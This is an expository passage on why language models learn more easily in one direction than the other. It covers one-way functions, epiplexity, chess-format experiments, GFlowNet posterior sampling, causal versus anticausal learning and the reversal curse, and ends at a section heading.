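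In experiments with 25-bit strings, transformers learned sparse rules more easily than dense ones. The researchers also trained a forward and a backward model on a language with a sparse forward rule until both had learned it perfectly. They then changed a few entries of the rule and trained both models for 400 more steps. With six entries changed, the forward model's loss was 0.367 and the backward model's was 0.387. With two changed, the losses were 0.347 and 0.353, a difference smaller than the reported margin of error.

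The proposed explanation for why human languages are simpler in the forward direction is that people can only pass on changes to a language that their listeners find easy to learn, and listeners hear sentences forward. Languages would then accumulate changes that are simple forward and, usually, more complicated backward. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it on any real language. It also doesn't explain why the gap is more than three times as large in French as in English.

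### Is the training objective indifferent to direction?

In *Reversal Invariance*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues that the next-token objective does not distinguish between forward and backward text, and concludes that matched forward and backward models should have indistinguishable learning curves. The paper includes no experiments, and the measurements in English and French contradict its conclusion.

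The argument is right that the lowest possible loss is the same in both directions. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this to any fixed token order, provided the model has learned the right probabilities for that order. But a model with limited computing power may come closer to the right probabilities in one order than in another.

Sahasrabudhe's proof goes wrong in the step from the objective to the learning curves. It reverses the text, but also reverses which tokens the network can see. Suppose we turn the innkeeper's note "Leave early" into "early Leave" and let the network read it from right to left. The network still predicts "early" from "Leave", so its loss is the same. A real backward model has to predict "Leave" from "early", which is a different task.

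Sahasrabudhe also argues that the objective overlooks the asymmetry of language. One measure of this asymmetry is the time-reversal divergence,

A = D(P ‖ Pᴿ) / n, as n grows

where P is the distribution of texts of n tokens and Pᴿ is the distribution of the same texts reversed. But a perfect forward model does learn the asymmetry. If we gave it reversed text, its expected loss per token would be the entropy rate plus A. The objective doesn't favour either reading order, but a model trained on it can still learn which way the text runs.

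### One-way functions

Cryptography has an exact version of the idea that some calculations are easier to do than to undo. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. More precisely, "easy" means that a program can compute f(x) in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of x in bits. "Infeasible to invert" means that, for a random x, any polynomial-time program A that receives f(x) almost always fails to find an input with that output:

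P(f(A(f(x))) = f(x)) < 1/nᶜ

for every constant c, once n is large enough. A function that is hard to invert only for a few unusual inputs doesn't qualify.

Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate for a one-way function. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also establish the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But private-key encryption, digital signatures and much else in cryptography depend on one-way functions existing.

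One-way functions matter here because of a property called symmetry of information. For ordinary entropy, it follows from the chain rule:

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

The same property holds, apart from a small error, for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. But the proof relies on an exhaustive search, so it doesn't apply to programs with a time limit.

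In the 1990s, Luc Longpré, Sarah Mocas and Osamu Watanabe showed that if symmetry of information held for time-limited programs, there would be no one-way functions. Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues proved a converse in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (2023). They showed that, for programs with access to random bits, one-way functions exist if and only if the symmetry fails for many of the pairs of strings that some fast program generates. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for another measure of complexity. In this sense, order can therefore matter to a time-limited observer if and only if one-way functions exist.

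### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

A learner with limited computing power may find data unpredictable because it is random, or because its pattern is too hard to work out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines measures of how much of the data looks random to such a learner and how much structure the learner can find in it.

Suppose we want to describe a dataset, X, as briefly as possible. We first write a program, P, that gives every possible dataset a probability. We then encode the actual dataset, which takes about −log₂ P(X) bits. The program must be able to calculate these probabilities, and to generate samples, within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

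length of P + average of −log₂ P(X)

The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the average of −log₂ P*(X), the part of the description that still looks random. The epiplexity, S_T(X), is the length of P*, the part that describes structure.

For example, take a million symbols from the even process, in which 1s come in blocks of even length. A very short program can treat every symbol as a fair coin toss, but then encoding the data takes a million bits. A program that tracks whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even cuts this to about 667,000 bits. If the tracking makes the program 300 bits longer, the program and encoded data together are still shorter for sequences of more than about 900 symbols. The epiplexity of the whole sequence is then a few hundred bits, and its time-bounded entropy is about 667,000 bits.

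The time limit makes no difference in this example because the rule is easy to follow, but it matters a lot for a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for a secure generator and a polynomial time limit, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output, while the epiplexity is close to zero. So a deterministic calculation can create apparent randomness, even though it can't increase ordinary entropy.

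### Noise and structure from three simple rules

Finzi and colleagues illustrate the two quantities with elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. A transformer received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the same row 48 steps later.

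| Rule | A cell becomes 1 if | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | its left neighbour is 0 | Low | Low |
| 30 | its left neighbour differs from "the cell or its right neighbour is 1" | High | Low |
| 54 | its own value differs from "at least one neighbour is 1" | Medium | High |

In the row for rule 30, "differs" means that exactly one of the two statements "the left neighbour is 1" and "the cell or its right neighbour is 1" is true. The row for rule 54 works the same way.

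Rule 15 shifts the pattern one place to the right and flips every cell. After 48 steps the flips cancel out and only the shift remains, so the transformer quickly learned to predict the result. Its loss never improved on rule 30. Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide, and the transformer's loss kept falling slowly as it learned more about these patterns.

These results depend heavily on the kind of learner. A short program could predict every row exactly by applying rule 30 to 64 cells 48 times, which takes only 3,072 simple updates. If the time limit allowed this, the data would have almost no time-bounded entropy by the formal definition. The transformers had to produce the final row without writing down the steps in between, and they didn't learn to do that.

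In another experiment, with 64 steps of rule 54, some transformers could write down intermediate rows. With little computing power, they did worse than transformers that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount, they suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. High epiplexity can therefore indicate that a model has learned many approximate regularities because it can't use the simple rule behind them.

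### Proof that order can matter

Finzi and colleagues prove that the total time-bounded entropy can depend on the order in which a predictor receives the data. They use a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function that pairs every string of n bits with a different string of n bits. Let X be n random bits and let Y = f(X). If H_poly is the time-bounded entropy with a polynomial time limit, then for every constant c,

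H_poly(Y) + H_poly(X | Y) > H_poly(X) + H_poly(Y | X) + c log₂ n

once n is large enough. The left side is the cost of predicting Y and then X, and the right side is the cost of predicting X and then Y. The proof has four steps:

1. X consists of n fair coin tosses. Because f pairs every input with a different output, Y is equally random. Each therefore has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits.
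2. A predictor that knows X can compute f(X), so H_poly(Y | X) is at most a constant.
3. Now take the best fast program for predicting X from Y, and draw one guess from its probabilities. The chance that the guess is right equals the average probability that the program gives to the correct X. Since f is one-way, this average must be less than 1/nᶜ.
4. The average of −log₂ of a probability is never less than −log₂ of the average probability. H_poly(X | Y) is therefore more than c log₂ n.

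For example, if n is 1,000 and the best fast program has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing X, its average loss must be at least 30 bits. The ordinary conditional entropy of X given Y is zero, because Y determines X.

The guaranteed gap is small compared with n, although stronger assumptions about f would give a larger one. The theorem also concerns only time-bounded entropy, so it doesn't show that one order contains more learnable structure. About learnable structure, Finzi and colleagues prove only that if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they estimate for natural data. The evidence that a model can learn more from the same data in a different order comes from experiments.

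### Running rule 30 backward

Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order on a transformer by arranging n cells in a ring and applying rule 30 eight times. The transformer's loss reached the theoretical minimum when the starting pattern came first. When the result came first and the transformer had to recover the starting pattern, its loss stayed above the minimum as n increased. They also wrote a program for rule 30 in a restricted language designed to describe what transformers can compute, which helps explain why the transformer succeeded in the forward direction.

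They say researchers believe rule 30 is one-way, but with only eight steps it can't be one-way in the strict sense. Each cell of the result depends on just 17 cells of the starting pattern, so a program could work around the ring, keeping a list of the patterns still possible, in time that grows only in proportion to n. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one direction can be much harder for a transformer to learn, but it doesn't test the theorem.

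### Chess games with the final board first

A chess experiment is more relevant to whether a harder order can teach a model more. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on a large collection of online games, written in one of two formats. One format gave the moves and then the final position of the pieces. The other gave the final position first and then the moves, still in the order they were played.

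The moves of a game determine the final position, so a perfect predictor would have the same total loss whichever came first. A model given the moves first can work out the position by following the game. If the position comes first, the model has to predict it without the moves, and then predict moves that lead to it.

The models had between 1 million and 160 million parameters and trained on about 5 billion characters. Putting the final position first raised both the loss and the epiplexity. With very little computing power, the order made no difference, probably because the models learned only superficial patterns common to both formats.

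The researchers then fine-tuned a model of each kind, with 10 million parameters, on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. Both models were about equally accurate at the first task, solving difficult chess puzzles. The second task was to judge which side was ahead in a position, and by how much, by choosing one of nine categories. The model that had trained with the final position first was considerably more accurate at this. In terms of the graded tests for knowledge, it was better at using what it had learned to answer a question it wasn't trained on.

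Finzi and colleagues suggest that the harder format, which put the board before the moves, made the model develop a better representation of the board. A simpler possible explanation is that this format resembled the examples for judging positions, which also began with a board and required a prediction after it. The moves-first model had seen boards only at the end of games, so it had never had to predict anything from one. But the puzzles were lists of moves, so if only familiarity mattered, the moves-first model should have done better on them, and it did not. A fairer test would give both models some practice with the position-judging format before comparing them.

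Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that the order with the lowest loss teaches a model the most. Loss measures what a model still can't predict, not how much it had to learn to predict the rest. A developer who compared the two chess formats by loss alone would have chosen the one that led to worse judgements of positions.

A harder order can help only if the learner can overcome some of the difficulty. Rule 30 had the highest loss of the three automata, but the transformer learned almost nothing from it, and the backward model of the primes learned very little about factoring. For ordinary text, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared only the losses, so their results don't show whether the backward models learned more or less that they could use in other tasks.

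### How reliable are the estimates of epiplexity?

Nobody can search through every possible program for the one that gives the shortest description, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how much higher the loss was at each step than it would have been with the final model:

estimated epiplexity = Σᵢ [loss of the model at step i on example i − loss of the final model on example i]

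On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for a very simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

But a model can also learn slowly because it is inefficient. Suppose the loss of two models falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3, but one model takes one million tokens and the other takes two million. The estimates would be one million and two million bits, even if both models ended up with the same knowledge. The researchers reduce this problem by choosing the model size and training settings that give the shortest total description.

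They acknowledge that the method also lacks a rigorous justification. It takes the number of bits needed to describe the data and the model together, then subtracts the number needed to describe the data using the final model. This step relies on symmetry of information, which doesn't hold in general for programs with a time limit. So even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take far too long to run.

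The paper's more rigorous method trains a student model on text generated by a teacher model. Reconstructing the student requires knowing which text the teacher generated, and the information needed to specify this text at each step is roughly the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Adding this up over all steps gives the length of an actual program for the student, with a known running time. The paper uses this method for chess.

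The simpler method usually gives estimates several times as large, although the two tend to rank datasets similarly. The number of bits therefore means little by itself, and large differences between datasets are more trustworthy than small ones. Both methods also cover only neural networks trained in a particular way, which is why rule 30 could appear to be noise.

### Structure that is useful elsewhere

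Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, regardless of what the structure is about. A network that memorises a long list of arbitrary product codes could have a high estimated epiplexity, because its loss would keep falling as it learned them. The codes would be useless for judging a chess position or answering a question about medicine. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

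They do find some signs of a connection. Web text had the highest epiplexity of the three kinds of data they compared, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images looked random. This ranking fits the observation that training on text prepares models for an unusually wide range of other tasks. But three datasets is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't test whether training on chess is more widely useful than training on images, as the ranking would suggest.

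They also re-examined a method of choosing training data that favours the kinds of text on which the loss is falling fastest. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way did better on a set of seven tasks and had higher estimated epiplexity. The higher epiplexity is not very surprising, because selecting text on which the loss falls quickly tends to increase the area that the estimate measures. Stronger evidence would come from predicting, before any fine-tuning, which of several orders of the same data will help most with a new task.

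## What does inferring hidden causes add to predicting what follows?

A writer often knows something that a predictor has to work out. The innkeeper can look at the bridge before writing a note, but a model that predicts the notes can only estimate the bridge's condition from earlier notes.

### Writing a mystery and solving it

Sutskever used a detective novel to illustrate this in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever argued that the better a model predicts it, the better it understands the text. However, the author may not have deduced anything, because an author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, as Finzi and colleagues point out.

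The two tasks require different calculations. Let z be the hidden cause, such as who committed the murder and how, and let y be the text. An author picks one z and writes a text from it. To find the probability of a given text, a predictor needs

P(y) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | z)

where the sum covers every cause that could have produced the text. The bridge has only two states, so for the innkeeper's notes this is easy. A novel could have an enormous number of plots. Finzi and colleagues argue that the problem isn't specific to next-token prediction. Any model that learns by maximising the probability of its data has to evaluate examples that something else produced, which can be much harder than producing examples of its own.

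In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) makes a related argument that text can be much harder to predict than to write. He gives the example of a list of short codes, each followed by the text from which someone calculated it with a hash function. Predicting the text from the code requires reversing the function, which is very hard. A list of products followed by their prime factors is also much easier to write than to predict. Similarly, a person can make up the word "mongo" without effort, but predicting that they will say it would take detailed knowledge of how they think.

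Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is a harder task than being a human. Some readers objected that this compares perfect performance on one task with ordinary performance on another. People don't perform the tasks of human life perfectly, and nobody could predict every signal from their own eyes. The more defensible conclusion is that the training objective keeps rewarding better inferences after a model reaches human ability, though the model may not learn to make them.

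The reward for an inference can also be tiny. If a novel has nine equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit reduces the loss by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, when the detective says the name. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is about 0.00002 nats per token, although knowing the culprit would also help predict the explanation that follows. A model might get some of this reward without following the clues. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) notes that classical detective novels have a remarkably consistent structure, so a model could learn which kinds of characters are usually guilty.

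### Experiments with missing information

To test whether a model can learn to make such inferences, Finzi and colleagues removed information from data that would otherwise be easy to predict. In their first experiment, each example started as a row of 32 random bits. They removed the first h bits, gave a transformer the rest, and trained it to predict the result of applying rule 30 four times to the complete row.

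With no bits missing, the transformer only had to apply the rule, but with two missing, four rows could have produced the result. A predictor can apply the rule to all four and compare the outcomes with the true result as it appears, one cell at a time. When the remaining candidates disagree about a cell, the predictor can't be certain of it, but seeing the cell rules some of them out. Once only one candidate is left, the predictor can be certain of the remaining cells. The total loss is about two bits, one for each missing bit.

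The transformer's loss did settle at h bits, but the computing power needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if the transformer tried every candidate. There are 1,024 candidates for ten missing bits and over a million for twenty. But as in the earlier experiment with rule 30, a program could avoid trying them all, because each cell of the result depends on only a few cells (here nine) of the original row. The experiment therefore shows how much computing power this transformer needed, which may be more than the inference requires.

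The second experiment used Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each example had its own random chain with eight symbols, described by a table with one row of probabilities for each symbol. The transformer received this table with h rows missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols from the chain.

The program that generated the sequence only had to look up the current symbol's row and draw the next symbol. A predictor can use the same row if it is in the table. If it is missing, the predictor has to estimate it from what followed that symbol earlier in the sequence. When all possible rows are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

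P(next symbol is D) = (times D has followed the current symbol + 1) / (earlier occurrences of the current symbol + 8)

For example, if the current symbol has occurred 12 times before and D followed it 9 times, the probability of D is 10/20, or 1/2.

When only some rows were missing, the transformer's final loss matched the lowest possible loss for a predictor that used both lookup and estimation. It first learned to look up rows, then learned to estimate the missing ones. Its estimated epiplexity, the measure of learned structure, was higher than when the table was complete or entirely missing, because one method is enough in those cases.

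This result is better evidence for Sutskever's claim than his detective novel example, because the researchers knew the lowest possible loss and could rule out that the transformer used cruder methods. The transformer learned to estimate missing probabilities from a sequence, which the program that generated the data did not do.

### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

Estimating the missing rows is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. One account treats this as implicit Bayesian inference about a hidden task, θ. For an ideal predictor,

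P(next token | prompt) = Σ_θ P(θ | prompt) P(next token | prompt, θ)

Suppose the training text contains many lists of number pairs. In 60% of the lists the second number is double the first, in 30% it is two more than the first, and in 10% it is the square of the first. All three rules fit a prompt that begins "2 → 4", so if the next line begins "3 →", an ideal predictor gives 6 a probability of 0.6, 5 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.1. If that line is "3 → 9", only squaring still fits, and the predictor will continue "4 →" with 16.

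The inference is implicit because the predictor never has to state the rule. The essay *Simulators*, by janus, describes the goal of such training as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". In the example, the prior is the 60%, 30% and 10%. It makes the predictor favour tasks that were common in training until the prompt contains enough evidence for another.

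The formula is exact for an ideal predictor, but a real model may not calculate anything like P(θ | prompt). The best evidence that models do this comes from small artificial cases, such as the Markov chains and the belief states that Shai and colleagues read from transformers. For language models, *From Evidence to Belief* found departures from Bayesian reasoning.

Sutskever also described an early case with natural text. OpenAI researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A reviewer's opinion influences the whole review, so estimating it from the first few sentences helps predict the rest.

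### What forward prediction leaves out

Next-token training rewards an inference only if it helps to predict later text. Some novels show the murderer committing the crime in the first chapter. To predict the rest of such a novel, a model has to work out what clues the murderer would leave. It could learn to do that perfectly and still be bad at identifying a murderer from clues.

Many useful questions don't follow the order of the text. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, give the example of a story that begins with a hungry cat and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. What happened in between? If X is the beginning, Z the missing middle and Y the ending, the answer is the posterior distribution

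P(Z | X, Y) = P(XZY) / Σ_Z′ P(XZ′Y)

A language model can easily calculate the numerator of this fraction for any proposed middle, such as "She ate a mouse." But the denominator is a sum over every possible middle, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible middles that are ten tokens long.

Writing the middle one token at a time still requires the sum, because the right probability for its first token depends on all the ways the story could get from that token to the given ending. If the model instead continues from the beginning as usual, it may write a middle that doesn't fit the ending.

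A user can put the beginning of a story, X, and its ending, Y, in a prompt and ask for the middle, Z, so that the model can infer the middle by forward prediction. The answers may be good, but nothing guarantees that the model produces each middle with the probability implied by its predictions of complete stories. The same problem arises when X is a question, Y is a known answer and Z is the reasoning that connects them.

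### When a model can't satisfy Bayes' rule

For some data, an efficient model that predicts well in one direction can't give consistent answers in the other. Finzi and colleagues prove this with a one-way permutation, f, the kind of function that they also used to prove that order can matter. X is again n random bits, and Y = f(X). Suppose a model can predict the pair in either order. Bayes' rule requires

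P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The proof compares the two sides:

1. A perfect forward predictor gives each X a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and then predicts Y with certainty. The left side is therefore 2⁻ⁿ, a loss of n bits.
2. Y is also uniformly random, so the average loss on P(Y) is at least n bits.
3. The two sides could then be equal for every string only if the model always recovered X from Y with certainty, which would mean inverting f.
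4. Because f is one-way, an efficient model's average loss on X given Y is more than c log₂ n bits, for every constant c, once n is large enough. So for at least one string, the left side is more than nᶜ times the right side.

If n is 1,000 and the model has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing X from Y, the two sides differ by a factor of more than a billion for at least one string. The conflict remains if the forward predictions are slightly wrong. If their average loss is up to ε bits above the minimum on each of X and Y, the factor is still more than nᶜ / 2²ᵋ.

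This inconsistency appears when someone gives the model Y and asks for X, so a model that only predicts X and then Y will never show it. Defenders of forward prediction therefore can't assume that such a model can always use Bayes' rule to infer X from Y. The hardness result depends on the unproven assumption that one-way permutations exist, and it doesn't establish how often ordinary questions are this hard.

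### Training a model to sample explanations

Many gaps in stories are much easier to fill than f is to invert, so a model may be able to learn a good approximation to the posterior. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to do this with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a method that trains a model to write each sequence with probability proportional to its score. They scored each middle Z by R(Z) = P(XZY), which the original language model can calculate, so training doesn't require the sum over all middles.

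Suppose the model could stop after "She ate" or go on to "She ate a mouse." If the longer version makes the whole story 50 times as probable, the model should stop there 50 times as often. Training compares pairs of stopping points in the same sequence and applies the penalty

(ln [q(longer) / q(shorter)] − ln [R(longer) / R(shorter)])²

where q is the model's probability of writing that version and stopping. If the penalty is zero for every pair, the model samples from the posterior exactly. After training, it can fill a new gap by writing one token at a time, without a separate search for each story.

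Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score instead, and tends to settle on a few high-scoring answers. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference by asking a model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Reinforcement learning made it output valid numbers, but some were still far more common than others. Every valid number got the same reward, so evening out their frequencies would not have raised the average. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence from a uniform distribution, which had been 3.37, to less than 0.0001.

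They also tested the method on five-sentence stories, where the model had to write the fourth sentence given the other four. On 100 new stories, its sentences had an average similarity score of 0.184 to the originals, compared with 0.094 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.081 with prompting alone. Similarity is only a rough test, since many sentences could fit, but GPT-4 ranked the three methods in the same order.

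The method helped most in arithmetic. The model could use a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan a series of steps. It learned from 50 worked solutions and 1,000 more problems with only the final answer. The training problems had three or four numbers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
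| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

For the 1,000 problems without worked solutions, the GFlowNet had to infer steps that could lead to the answer. Supervised fine-tuning can't use such problems, which may explain part of its lower accuracy. Reinforcement learning found sequences that got high scores but weren't valid calculator steps.

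GFlowNet fine-tuning had a less consistent advantage in judging whether a sentence from a movie review was subjective, where the hidden Z was the reason for the judgement. With 20 labelled examples, it was right 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.1% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 87.7%.

Hu and colleagues say that their method improves a model's inference but not its knowledge. The scores come from the original language model, so if that model overestimates how often hungry cats catch mice, the new one will write about mice too often. The method also produces hidden causes only as text. It can't infer that a bridge was closed if the original model has never learned a connection between bridges and notes.

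Later researchers have applied GFlowNets to other kinds of reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) estimates the posterior over explanations that connect a question about an image to its answer, and *FlowRL* (2025) trains reasoning models to match a distribution of rewards. *GFlowPO* (2026) uses GFlowNets to find better prompts, and lists earlier applications to mathematics, puzzles and finding varied prompts that make a model misbehave. Outside language, *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) mentions the use of GFlowNets in phylogenetic inference, which reconstructs how species are related.

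*Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) tries to avoid the extra training. It prompts a model to write reasoning that leads to a given conclusion, then favours the steps that are more probable under this prompt than under an ordinary one. But the answer to a new problem is unknown, so the prompt has to leave the conclusion blank, and the method is then at best a rough substitute for the posterior.

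### Causal and anticausal learning

The relation between cause and effect also determines what a learner can gain from more data. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal learning, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effect. Recognising a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image.

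The main assumption is that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. For example, what the innkeeper writes when the bridge is closed doesn't depend on how often it closes. If floods make closures more common, P(note | bridge) stays the same, but P(bridge | note) changes because it depends on both the mechanism and the frequency of closures.

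This affects semi-supervised learning, in which a learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. In causal learning, the inputs are causes, so the unlabelled ones shouldn't help. A guest who watches the bridge for a year without reading any notes learns nothing about what the innkeeper writes.

In anticausal learning, the inputs are effects, and unlabelled ones can help. Suppose a guest has learned from a few mornings that the innkeeper always writes "Leave early" when the bridge is closed and does so one time in nine when it is open. After the floods, the guest collects many notes without seeing the bridge, and 5/9 of them say "Leave early". If p is the share of mornings with a closed bridge, then

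p + (1 − p)/9 = 5/9

so p = 1/2. The guest can then calculate that the bridge is now closed on 9/10 of the mornings with that note, without having seen the bridge since the floods. This wouldn't work if the innkeeper wrote the same kinds of notes whether the bridge was open or closed.

Unlabelled images of digits can also help if images of the same digit tend to form a cluster. A learner can then find the clusters from the unlabelled images, and needs only a few labels to identify which digit each cluster represents.

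Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction on published results. In one comparison of regression methods, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets they had classified as anticausal (p = 0.016), but usually made little improvement on nine causal datasets (p = 0.65). The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the researchers classified the datasets by their own judgement, and nine datasets are too few to rule out a small benefit on the causal datasets.

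*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to language tasks. It treats one text as the cause of another if someone wrote the second in response to the first. Summarising an article is causal, and judging a reviewer's opinion from the review is anticausal. Answering questions can be either. In one well-known dataset, people wrote questions about a passage they were given, so the answers came first. In another, the questions were real search queries and the answers came later. Jin and colleagues report that the results of over 100 studies of semi-supervised learning are consistent with the theory.

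They also tested a prediction about description length. Let K be the length of the shortest program that describes a probability distribution. If the cause C and the mechanism share no information, then, apart from a constant,

K(P(C)) + K(P(E | C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C | E))

where E is the effect. To update the left side after the floods, we would change only how often the bridge closes. On the right side, we would have to change both the frequencies of the notes and what they imply about the bridge. This doesn't conflict with the equal entropy of forward and backward text, because K measures how long it takes to describe the probabilities, not how unpredictable the data is.

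Nobody can calculate K exactly, so Jin and colleagues measured code lengths instead. They used translations between English, Spanish and French, where the original sentence is the cause and the translation is the effect. They trained models on growing portions of the data and used each model to encode the next portion. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the code lengths typically reflected the causal direction. These lengths also depend on how quickly the models learn, so they are only indirect evidence about the shortest descriptions.

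The assumption of independence is less likely to hold for language than for physical mechanisms. Jin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who knows the students and chooses questions to suit them, so the questions contain information about how the students are likely to answer. A mystery writer may also break the assumption by choosing the murderer based on the clues that character could plausibly leave.

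## Why can a model learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other?

A model that has learned that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" (both are invented) often can't say who directed the film. Models also learn to multiply more easily than to factor, but that isn't surprising, because factoring a large product takes a lot of computation. Naming the director takes almost none, since the model only has to look up the same pair starting from the film. The cause must therefore lie in what training changes inside the model.

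### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities. In 30 facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", and in another 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, as examples of statements that can be reversed.

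| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to scoring, because it is harder to reproduce a description exactly than a name.

The model might have learned a reverse link too weak to change its answers. To check, the researchers gave it a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, on models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Changing the training settings, adding more facts and switching to Meta's Llama-1 didn't help either.

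When the prompt contained the statement and three worked examples, nearly all sizes of GPT-3 reversed it every time, so the models could do the logic. They failed only when they had to retrieve the fact from their parameters.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When given those parents and asked for their children, it succeeded for only 33%, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him as her son. The comparison favours recall from child to parent because it included only parents whom GPT-4 had already named when given the child. A test that started from a list of parents would have favoured the other direction. The invented facts are better evidence because the researchers knew which order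 the model had seen.

Another possible explanation is that models don't learn that "father of" and "son of" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training small transformers from scratch on invented families. For the test families, the training text gave each relationship in only one order, such as "A is the father of B". In the best settings, the transformers answered questions like "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy, although the training text never stated whose son B was. They reached only about 50% on questions like "Who is the father of B?", which repeat the words of the training sentence.

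So the transformers had learned how the two relations are connected. They could answer the question about the son because it gives A and asks for B, in the same order as the training sentence. The gap was similar for symmetric relations such as friendship, but it almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text stated in both orders.

### Newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question asks for whatever comes second in the Wikipedia text, here the club, and the reverse question asks for the band. To exclude facts that a model had never learned, the researchers compared its answers to the two questions only on facts it could complete when given the original passage.

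Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

These gaps are much smaller than those for the invented celebrities, probably because a large model's training data states many facts in both orders. When researchers control the order, newer models still fail to recall facts in reverse. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 model on facts about parents and children. It answered at least 99% of questions correctly in the order it had seen, and at most 3% in the other. Its answers could be at most 32 tokens long, which left little room for reasoning.

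In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, concludes that the models have the knowledge in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

The second half of this conclusion seems too strong, because a list of options turns a reverse question into several forward ones. Given four bands to choose from, a model could recall where each first played and pick the one that matches, without needing any link from the club to the band. Reasoning could help in the same way, if the model generates likely bands and checks each one.

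A program could search for the right name among 30 invented celebrities by running the model forward once for each name and applying Bayes' rule. The information is therefore in the model and easy to extract, unlike the input of a one-way function. But a model that answers immediately doesn't do this search, and the list of candidates would be very long for a question about anyone in the world.

### What a training step changes

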